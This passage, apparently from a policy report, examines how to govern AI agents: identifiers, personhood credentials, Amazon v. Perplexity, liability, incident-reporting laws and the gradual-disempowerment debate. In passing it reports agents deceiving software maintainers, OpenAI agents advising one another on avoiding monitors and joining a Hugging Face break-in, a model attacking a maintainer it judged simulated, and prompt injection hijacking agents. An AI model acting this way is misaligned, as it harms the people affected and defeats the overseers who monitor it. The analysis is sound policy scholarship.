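An agency could make that check only if commenters had a reliable way to prove who or what they were. Agents could carry an agent identifier, a checkable label showing that an actor is an AI agent and who is responsible for it. People could use a personhood credential, which proves that an account belongs to a real, distinct person without revealing which one. Liability rules determine who pays for the harm an agent does, but a victim can use them only after finding someone to sue.

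### Labels for agents

An aircraft's tail number identifies one particular plane and leads an inspector to its history of maintenance and incidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar identifier for AI. Part of it identifies the AI system and part identifies the instance, meaning one user's running copy with its own history. Two instances of the same model may deserve different treatment, for example if a prompt injection has taken over one. The identifier could also link to a description of the system, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents it started.

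Suppose someone tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts ten other agents to make them. If the phone company required labels, police could follow the links from one caller back to the original agent, then ask the company running it for the user's name. Chan and colleagues concede that police could often trace the callers' internet addresses instead, so in this case labels might only save time.

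If anyone could copy an agent's label, a fraudster could use it to blame a fraud on an innocent person. Fraudsters might alter a label in transit, forge a new one or attach someone else's genuine label to a different agent. Encryption, digital signatures and methods for tying a label to a particular message offer some protection against each of these attacks.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. MJ Rathbun's operator could then have stayed anonymous to the public, and Shambaugh would still have had a way to bring a claim.

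Another proposal is to give agents separate channels, which a website could close in an emergency while people kept using the site. Certificates could show which tools an agent has or how often a person reviews its actions. Website certificates have a discouraging record, though. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, evidently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want one.

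The main drawbacks of labelling agents are the risks to privacy and to people who run their own agents. A long-lived label could reveal much about its user's habits, and attackers could use it to pick out valuable targets. Whistleblowers have good reasons to avoid any system that stores their names. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no company to issue a label and could lose access to services that require one. In 2024, Chan and colleagues therefore recommended limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and wanted unlabelled agents to keep some access.

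### The standards now in use

Many online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. A service can use an OAuth token to identify whose account an agent is using, but not to connect the agent's activity there with what it does elsewhere. OAuth also works only on services that have accounts, so it would not help the moderator of a wiki that people can edit without one.

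With a newer method, Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to websites with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key published by the company running the agent. OpenAI has used signatures of this kind for ChatGPT's web agent. These signatures show which company sent a request, but not necessarily which user wanted it or whether the user approved it. AP2's mandates, described earlier, record the user's approval for purchases.

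These standards cover different parts of the problem, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers a delegation from start to finish. A complete standard would have to record who gave an agent its authority, what limits applied, whether the agent passed any of that authority to other agents, and when the authority ended.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) illustrates how much a strong link between operator and agent would require. It combines a biometric check on the operator, an identity record on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof of which program the agent ran. Few people would accept these steps for a routine task such as booking a restaurant. Even a perfect proof would not show that the agent had acted sensibly, since an unmodified agent can still follow instructions on a malicious web page.

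Labels would have helped in several of the cases described earlier. DseWiki's moderator could have contacted OpenAI in June, and Philadelphia police would have known at once that a program had sent the murder tip. But both companies would have had to label agents they did not expect to write on other people's websites.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites may also use labels to keep agents out, as a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. In October, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) accused Perplexity of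 refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI shopping bots from making purchases on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on August 4.

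Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore held that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, which supported this conclusion. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

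The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider. Amazon lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

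The judges limited the ruling to the hacking laws and the facts before them, so it does not give agents a right to enter any shop. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on the evening of September 20, showing shoppers a notice that unauthorised agents violated conditions the shoppers had accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

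Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Shops have good reasons to want to know when an agent is ordering, such as preventing fraud. But a shop that can recognise every agent can also exclude them all, including one that would have found the customer a better price elsewhere. The appeals court wrote that barring Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

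Agents will have little reason to identify themselves if sites block them for doing so. Chan and colleagues suggested a compromise in 2024 that would create a better incentive. Under it, a site would admit unlabelled agents but limit how fast they could work. Amazon has no obvious reason to agree, because it has its own AI shopping assistant and wants customers to see its personalised pages.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that the ruling may move the legal risk to customers. If the shopper is the one accessing the site, Amazon might sue the shopper. People would then have to check the terms of every site their agent might visit, which would remove much of the reason to use an agent. Goldman also expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users, with no clear point at which the provider itself becomes the one acting. A court could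 well treat the provider as the one acting if its agent visited Amazon from the provider's own servers.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Labels do not stop agents from posing as people. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, have become unreliable as programs have become better at solving them. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose replacing them with credentials that would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are.

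To get a proof-of-personhood credential, a person would apply to an issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, and show that they are real and do not already have one from that issuer. The evidence might be a passport, an in-person visit or an iris scan. The person's phone would create a secret key, and the issuer would register the matching public key. When a website asked for proof, the phone would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website would learn that the visitor held a valid credential, but not which one.

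The website also needs to know whether the same person has already opened an account. One common solution is for the phone to calculate a separate pseudonym for each site:

*pseudonym = H(secret key, name of the site)*

*H* is a hash function, which turns its input into a random-looking string that nobody can practically reverse. A person always has the same pseudonym on a given forum, so the forum can limit them to one account and ban them permanently. The same person has a different pseudonym at an online clinic, and the two sites cannot tell that they share a user, even if they and the issuer compare records. Adler and colleagues consider this unlinkability as essential as the limit of one credential per person.

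Such a system would have seriously hindered the Zurich researchers on Reddit, who used 34 accounts and would have needed 34 people's credentials. But it would not have shown whether a person wrote the comments, because someone with a genuine credential can let an agent do all the writing. Adler and colleagues see a legitimate use in this, since a person could vouch for an agent without giving their name. The people dealing with the agent would know that someone had vouched for it but still could not sue that person.

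### Objections to personhood credentials

Unlinkability protects people after they have enrolled, but the issuer still has to collect enough information to recognise a second application from the same person. World, formerly Worldcoin, issues a credential of this kind after scanning a person's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in the country, citing complaints that it had given people too little information and had collected data from minors. World says it does not need to keep the images, but people may still reasonably hesitate, because they cannot replace their irises after a leak.

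Credentials could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have no suitable phone or cannot travel to an enrolment office. If a government required a credential for public comments, some of the people its rules affect most might be unable to submit them. Accepting several kinds of evidence would help, but an issuer that accepts weaker evidence will also approve more fake identities.

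Renting is harder to prevent than forgery, because a rented credential is genuine. In 2023 the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported a black market where World credentials sold for as little as $30. At that price, sending the 1,001 comments in Weiss's Medicaid experiment under separate credentials would have cost about $30,000. This would deter a student but not a well-funded lobbying campaign. An issuer can make renting less convenient by requiring people to confirm their identity regularly, but this also inconveniences honest users. Unlinkability also prevents the issuer from noticing that someone is using one person's credential on a hundred sites at once.

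Critics worry most about the issuer's power. A government that controlled the only credential could deny it to its opponents and so shut them out of much of online life. It could also secretly issue itself 10,000 extra credentials and use them to fill a consultation with fake supporters. No website could distinguish these from real citizens, and the system's privacy protections would help to hide the fraud.

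Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one decides who counts as a person. But one person could then get a credential from each. With five issuers, an operator who might otherwise have posed as fifty commenters in a consultation could still pose as five. For many purposes, that much duplication is acceptable in return for limiting any one issuer's power, but it would be much harder to accept in a binding vote.

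### When an agent's contract binds its principal

US law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A federal law from 2000, which also covers New York, upholds such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If an agent buys its owner a second, identical snowboard, the purchase is therefore probably valid.

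Attribution is harder when an agent exceeds its instructions. If the agent makes a poor purchase within its spending limit, the buyer has little ground for complaint against the seller. If it pays $2,000 when the limit was $1,500, the outcome may depend on whether the seller knew of the limit or could reasonably rely on the agent. A signed mandate would settle much of that question. If the seller planted instructions that made the agent overpay, ordinary rules against fraud should help the buyer.

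The 1999 act also lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them and the person acts promptly. The rule can help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but it does not clearly cover a mistake by the shopper's own agent, which is now the more likely problem. In their official comments, the drafters wrote that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to interpret the law accordingly.

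### Wrong information, damage and defective software

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

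The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that promises a refund or quotes a price, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another.

An individual operator with no customers is harder to hold responsible. Under US law, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to prove a false statement of fact and at least negligence by the person responsible. MJ Rathbun's article was mostly opinion about Shambaugh's motives, and opinion is difficult to sue over. If the article had falsely accused him of a crime, a court could ask whether a careful operator would let an agent publish articles about named people without reading the articles first. An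 employer usually pays for harm an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful, but courts have not settled whether a similar rule should apply to AI agents.

Such rules deter carelessness only if victims can find the operator:

*expected cost to the operator = chance of being identified × damages*

If an agent does $10,000 of harm and the victim has a one in 20 chance of identifying its operator, the operator faces an expected cost of $500. An operator who considers only money would not spend $1,000 on supervision to prevent the harm. If identity binding reliably linked agents to their operators, the expected cost would approach $10,000. Stricter liability without better identification would mostly affect operators already willing to identify themselves.

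The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court may presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product through updates.

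The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not help a customer whose agent overpaid or a volunteer whom an agent insulted. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might exclude claims against OpenClaw's unpaid contributors. However, a company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold could be liable.

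The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI where somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Industry groups had called it unnecessary, while consumer groups wanted to keep it because product liability law left gaps. *AI Identity* concludes that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. This is true of laws written specifically for agents, but contract, negligence and product law already cover much of what they do.

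### Should an agent be a legal person?

A company can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits without being human, so some people have suggested a similar status for AI. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and Parliament concluded in 2020 that such a status was unnecessary. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to AI.

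Supporters argue that an agent with its own assets could compensate a victim if its operator disappeared. Salib and Goldstein make a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), that capable future AI systems would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property and enforce contracts, because they would then have something to lose from conflict.

The best argument against legal personality for AI agents is that operators could use it to avoid liability. Suppose an operator puts $100 in an agent's wallet and lets it trade, and the agent causes a loss of $50,000. If the agent alone were liable, the victim could recover no more than $100. The law could require each agent to carry insurance, but it could just as well require operators to carry it, without making agents legal persons. Punishment is also unlikely to work on an agent as it does on people,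 since the operator can delete the agent and start a copy.

The law has a gap where abandoned agents hold money, but courts could deal with it in narrower ways than giving agents rights. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and the court can sell the ship to pay the debt without accepting that ships have rights. A similar procedure could let a court seize an abandoned agent's wallet, at least where the issuer of its coins could freeze and replace them.

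### Agents built to obey the law

All these rules work after the fact, through the fear of having to pay. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals tell them to. They are especially concerned about "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their principals but willing to commit crimes for them. A human employee might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an obedient agent has neither, so developers would have to build in a substitute.

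To make this possible, they suggest that the law could place duties on agents without giving them rights or full legal personality. A court could then decide whether an agent broke the law without first establishing what its principal knew. They consider the rule most urgent for agents that work for governments, where it would address Lazar and Cuéllar's worry about an obedient AI bureaucracy.

Many legal questions have no clear answer, however. An agent that refused whenever an action might be illegal would be of little use, and one that acted on its own reading of the law would be making decisions that belong to courts. Laws also differ between countries, and some are unjust. An agent that strictly obeyed a repressive government's laws could help enforce them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is easier to defend for serious crimes such as fraud and hacking, where lawyers would rarely disagree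 about what is illegal.

It would also not prevent some of the harms described earlier. The pricing agents, for example, probably broke no competition law. A model could also convince itself that a law did not apply if it reasoned like Mythos 5, which repeatedly concluded that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated. Training an agent to respect the law would therefore have to include training it to be honest about the facts.

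### Which incidents developers must report

California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". The table compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
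| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If AISI's test had been a reportable incident that a developer discovered on July 28, the developer would have had until August 12 to report it in California and until July 31 in New York. A short deadline helps the authorities respond while an agent may still be active. Companies object that they often don't understand an incident within three days, and Anthropic did change its explanation of its own incidents between July and September. A brief early report with later corrections would address most of that objection.

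The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

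Almost none of the incidents described earlier would clearly qualify. The false murder tip injured nobody and involved no attempt to deceive Anthropic. In AISI's test, the agent deceived software maintainers, not its developer. MJ Rathbun's operator was not a large developer, so the laws would not apply to that person. OpenAI's agents come closest, because they advised one another on avoiding monitors, but a regulator would still have to show that they deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater.

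The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader in that it also covered a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state later amended the act to follow California's more closely. Supporters of the narrower wording can argue that officials would otherwise receive too many minor reports to handle, and a first scan of Anthropic's records did flag millions of transcripts. But a regulator told only about disasters will not learn of the smaller failures that might precede them.

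Neither law would have shortened the delay in telling Philadelphia police, because reports go to state officials and the deadline starts only once the developer has found the problem. A duty to notify the owner of an affected website, like the duty to notify people after a data breach, would have helped the police and DseWiki's moderator more.

### Disclosure and human control

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments to the act postponed its requirements for high-risk systems but not this one. A company that violates it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

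Disclosure would help someone who received a friendly message from a sales agent and did not know it was an AI. It would do less against a political swarm, whose operators intend to deceive and may be outside Europe. Disclosure also does not identify who is responsible for an agent. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that a person could know they were dealing with an AI and still not know which one. MJ Rathbun disclosed on its website that it was an AI, but this did not help Shambaugh find its operator.

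Singapore has focused on how organisations should run agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises them to limit an agent's tools and data before starting it, name the people accountable for it and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people who approve many actions may come to trust the system too much. The framework is voluntary. A careful company can use it as a checklist, but a hobbyist running an OpenClaw agent will probably never read it.

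On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An agreement could help with agents that work across borders, since police in Philadelphia and a moderator in Germany depend on companies elsewhere. Its value will depend on details that governments have yet to negotiate, especially whether human control requires a person to approve each payment an agent makes or only to have set a spending limit in advance.

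### Institutions for agents

Most of these rules deal with one agent and the people responsible for it. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that good behaviour by individual agents will not be enough, because the rules under which agents interact also shape what they do together. The paper opens with the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. Around 700 took part in the break-in.

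Törnberg draws on research into how people manage shared resources and produce reliable knowledge. Human institutions rely on reputation, which means little for an agent that its operator can copy or replace. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable for agents, with records of what each agent did and which model it used. Without a way to identify operators, a banned agent could return under a new name.

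Scientific publishing is the test case, because agents can write papers much faster than people can review them. Törnberg proposes that operators earn credits by having their agents review papers and spend credits to submit their own. If every paper needed three reviews, an operator who submitted 1,000 papers would have to supply 3,000 reviews. This would stop operators from flooding a journal and leaving the reviewing to others, but it would also encourage careless reviews and deals between friendly operators. Törnberg suggests that reviewers also assess one another's reviews.

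Adding reviewers does not help much if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses an error 20 percent of the time. If they are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time, but if they are copies that fail on the same papers, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time. Törnberg would therefore choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. Claudius and its AI manager were not independent in this way because they ran on the same model.

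People would still set the agents' goals and decide which risks were acceptable, while the agents chose their methods. Törnberg also wants independent appeals against agents' decisions, and a scientific record that can be revised in light of later evidence. People should also be able to challenge the decisions of those in charge, because a well-run group of agents could serve a bad purpose effectively.

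These principles come from studies of human beings, and agents may respond to them differently. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, then comparing what they achieve and whether they follow their instructions. Researchers cannot do this with human societies, because the people and their history change along with the rules. Törnberg's paper reports no results yet. Its working example is MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that Törnberg designed and runs. The journal has rules that software can read and a public log of every decision.

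Experiments on such a journal could show which rules lead participating agents to write accurate papers and honest reviews, but they would reveal less about agents that avoid the journal altogether. OpenAI's agents were officially supposed to work alone, but they built their own way of cooperating. Törnberg accepts that informal practices can undermine formal rules and wants experimenters to look for such practices, including by deliberately trying to corrupt the system.

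## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of human influence

Rules that assign responsibility for an agent's actions do little about actions nobody objects to. A company may let agents choose its suppliers, a ministry may let them draft its regulations, and a voter may ask one how to vote. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such choices could together deprive people of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no agent sought power. The harm would build gradually, unlike a sudden failure such as the 2010 flash crash, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop it. They think the loss could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

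### The argument step by step

The argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions' need for people. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays for their work. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. This need gives people influence without anyone intending it, and the influence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

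AI could reduce the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly every kind of mental work better and more cheaply than people, workers might have no other jobs to move to. They would then have less money to spend as customers, and their strikes would put less pressure on employers.

Competition rewards firms that delegate more to AI, because a firm that checks every decision will be slower than a rival that does not. States face similar pressure from military rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

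How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that delegate heavily start with 10 percent of a market and grow by 5 percent a year, while the others grow by 2 percent. The heavy delegators would take about 76 years to reach half the market. If they grew by 12 percent a year, they would take less than 24.

Finally, losses in one area can spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did to protect their sales. Even a good remedy can shift the loss to another area. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty but makes citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

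Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because automated industries outbid them.

All four main premises are empirical, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
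|---|---|
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Historical research, some of it disputed |
| AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work | A forecast, supported by rapid progress but not yet by experience across the economy |
| Those who delegate more outcompete those who delegate less | Mixed: agents speed up some work, but the shops they have run have mostly lost money |
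| Losses spread between areas faster than people can correct them | Historical examples of harmful lobbying and propaganda, but no direct test with AI |

### A state that lives on automated firms

The first premise is the easiest to check because some governments already rely on income that takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, and most research on them concerns oil exporters.

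Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. If the people who pay a quarter of that $80 billion stopped working and spending for a year, the government would lose $20 billion, or 20 percent of its revenue, and probably more because profits would fall too.

Now suppose that agents do most of the work. Government revenue has grown to $150 billion, of which people pay $30 billion and three automated firms pay $40 billion each. The same protest would cost the government $7.5 billion, or 5 percent of its revenue. If one of the firms moved abroad, the government would lose $40 billion, or 27 percent. The finance minister would find it much easier to refuse the protesters than the firm, even though elections were still free and nobody had lost a legal right.

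Research on oil gives some support to this worry. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Ross found tentative support for three explanations: governments used oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they spent it on security forces, and fewer people moved into the industrial and service jobs that help citizens organise. Automation could plausibly have all three effects.

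The causal claim is disputed. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The oil research may therefore be better evidence about what keeps dictatorships in power than about what ends democracies.

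The comparison also fails in other ways. A government can own an oil field, which cannot move, but automated firms may have private owners and can threaten to leave, so the state could become dependent on those owners instead of independent of everyone. Oil exporters sell mostly to foreigners, whereas many automated firms would still need domestic customers with money, which gives them some reason to support redistribution. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, and a state with capable enough AI might not. Lazar and Cuéllar raise a similar worry about an obedient bureaucracy.

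### Seven ways institutions could fail

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, examines how the erosion might happen inside particular institutions. It describes government as a loop in which citizens send in demands and information, officials turn these into decisions, and the public learns of the decisions and responds. It identifies seven failures that could break the loop.

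| Failure | What happens | Example of their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | People who rely on a few similar models describe problems in similar ways | Texts by models contain a narrower range of ideas than texts by people |
| Belief reinforcement | A personal assistant hardens its user's existing views | OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Congested bureaucracy | Offices receive more submissions than staff can read | Activists' requests for records tied up election staff in Maricopa County, Arizona, after the 2020 election |
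| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs less to make than to check | Calls with a fake Joe Biden voice reached about 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024 |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably reconstruct why a system made a decision | A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer |
| Normative centralization | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Models reflect the ideological commitments of their creators |
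| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | Research on oil states |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures are already visible to some degree. Their evidence is stronger on how each failure could start than on whether an institution has lost its ability to respond to the public. The activists in Arizona needed no AI, and the evidence for power concentration is largely an analogy. The evidence for belief reinforcement is mixed. The draft cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 used personal data to persuade, but personal details added very little in the large British study described earlier.

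Their most useful point may be that congestion, floods of content and concentration of power could all occur even if models did exactly what their users wanted. A million honest, polite comments would still overwhelm an office that could read only ten thousand. Some safety training could make other failures worse, since training a model to avoid controversial answers may also narrow the range of ideas it offers.

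### Agents have owners

Critics of the disempowerment argument argue that agents are property and that their owners still have wants. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that if human labour became worthless and AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to owners of capital, who are people. Those people could have capable agents invest for them, so they need not fall behind. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Firms would therefore still compete to supply what people with money wanted.

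This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone would lose influence, but people who live on wages and own no shares could still lose theirs. Davidson accepts this and expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, similarly warns that concentrated wealth and power could leave only "the façade of democracy". If these critics are right, spreading ownership of AI companies more widely would deal with much of the problem.

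Ownership does not guarantee control, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument about England's landed aristocracy, who were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Defenders of the disempowerment argument also mention His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the king's name although he has no say in them. Critics answer that English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, which were impossible to miss. That is a good reply about the kings, but it does not address the landowners, who declined without a revolution.

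### Voters and protesters can push back

People may also use laws and elections to change course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or status organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

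A case from Taiwan supports this view. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that when fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread there in 2024, the government brought 447 randomly selected citizens together for online discussions. Parliament then passed a law based on the citizens' proposals, and such advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. But regulating fraudulent advertisements costs the economy little, whereas limiting useful agents would reduce income.

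Kulveit and colleagues expect many attempts at control to fail because a country that restricts agents may fall behind others economically and militarily. Restrictions would therefore need international agreement. They also fear that automated surveillance and policing could stop protests before they grow. The Luddites, who broke machines, had little lasting effect even without such surveillance. Jedlička's criticism is still important because it shows that the outcome depends on political conflict, which Kulveit and colleagues examine only briefly.

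Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with help from more capable AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the same process may weaken the institutions that would have to respond. A parliament that depends on three automated firms for most of its revenue will find them harder to regulate than it would have ten years earlier. Waiting is therefore safest when a decision is easy to reverse, and much riskier when it would create a powerful group with an interest in keeping it in place.

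### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for expecting slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it and adopting those products, and expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, societies will have time to notice bad delegations and reverse them.

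More recent work shows how much this depends on institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think people and organisations will limit the pace of social change. They write that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI systems that improve themselves.

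Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require a sudden jump in ability, so slow change would not refute it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Slow change can also be irreversible. A company can switch off its purchasing agents in an afternoon, but if it dismissed its buyers ten years earlier and nobody has trained for the job since, it may have no one to do the work.

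Another criticism comes from Farrell and Shalizi (2026), who argue in *AI as Social Technology* that large models should not be treated as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people. This usefully corrects talk of machines taking power from people, but it is largely compatible with gradual disempowerment, because people can lose influence over markets and bureaucracies even though these have no desires of their own.

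### Could loyal agents protect people?

Agents might also strengthen ordinary people. Someone facing an insurer's lawyers, for example, could have an agent that knows the law as well as they do. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI, which reliably serves human interests, could increase people's effective control, because people are often selfish or incompetent. Leaders could also ask truthful AI advisers whether their policies would eventually cause them to lose power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

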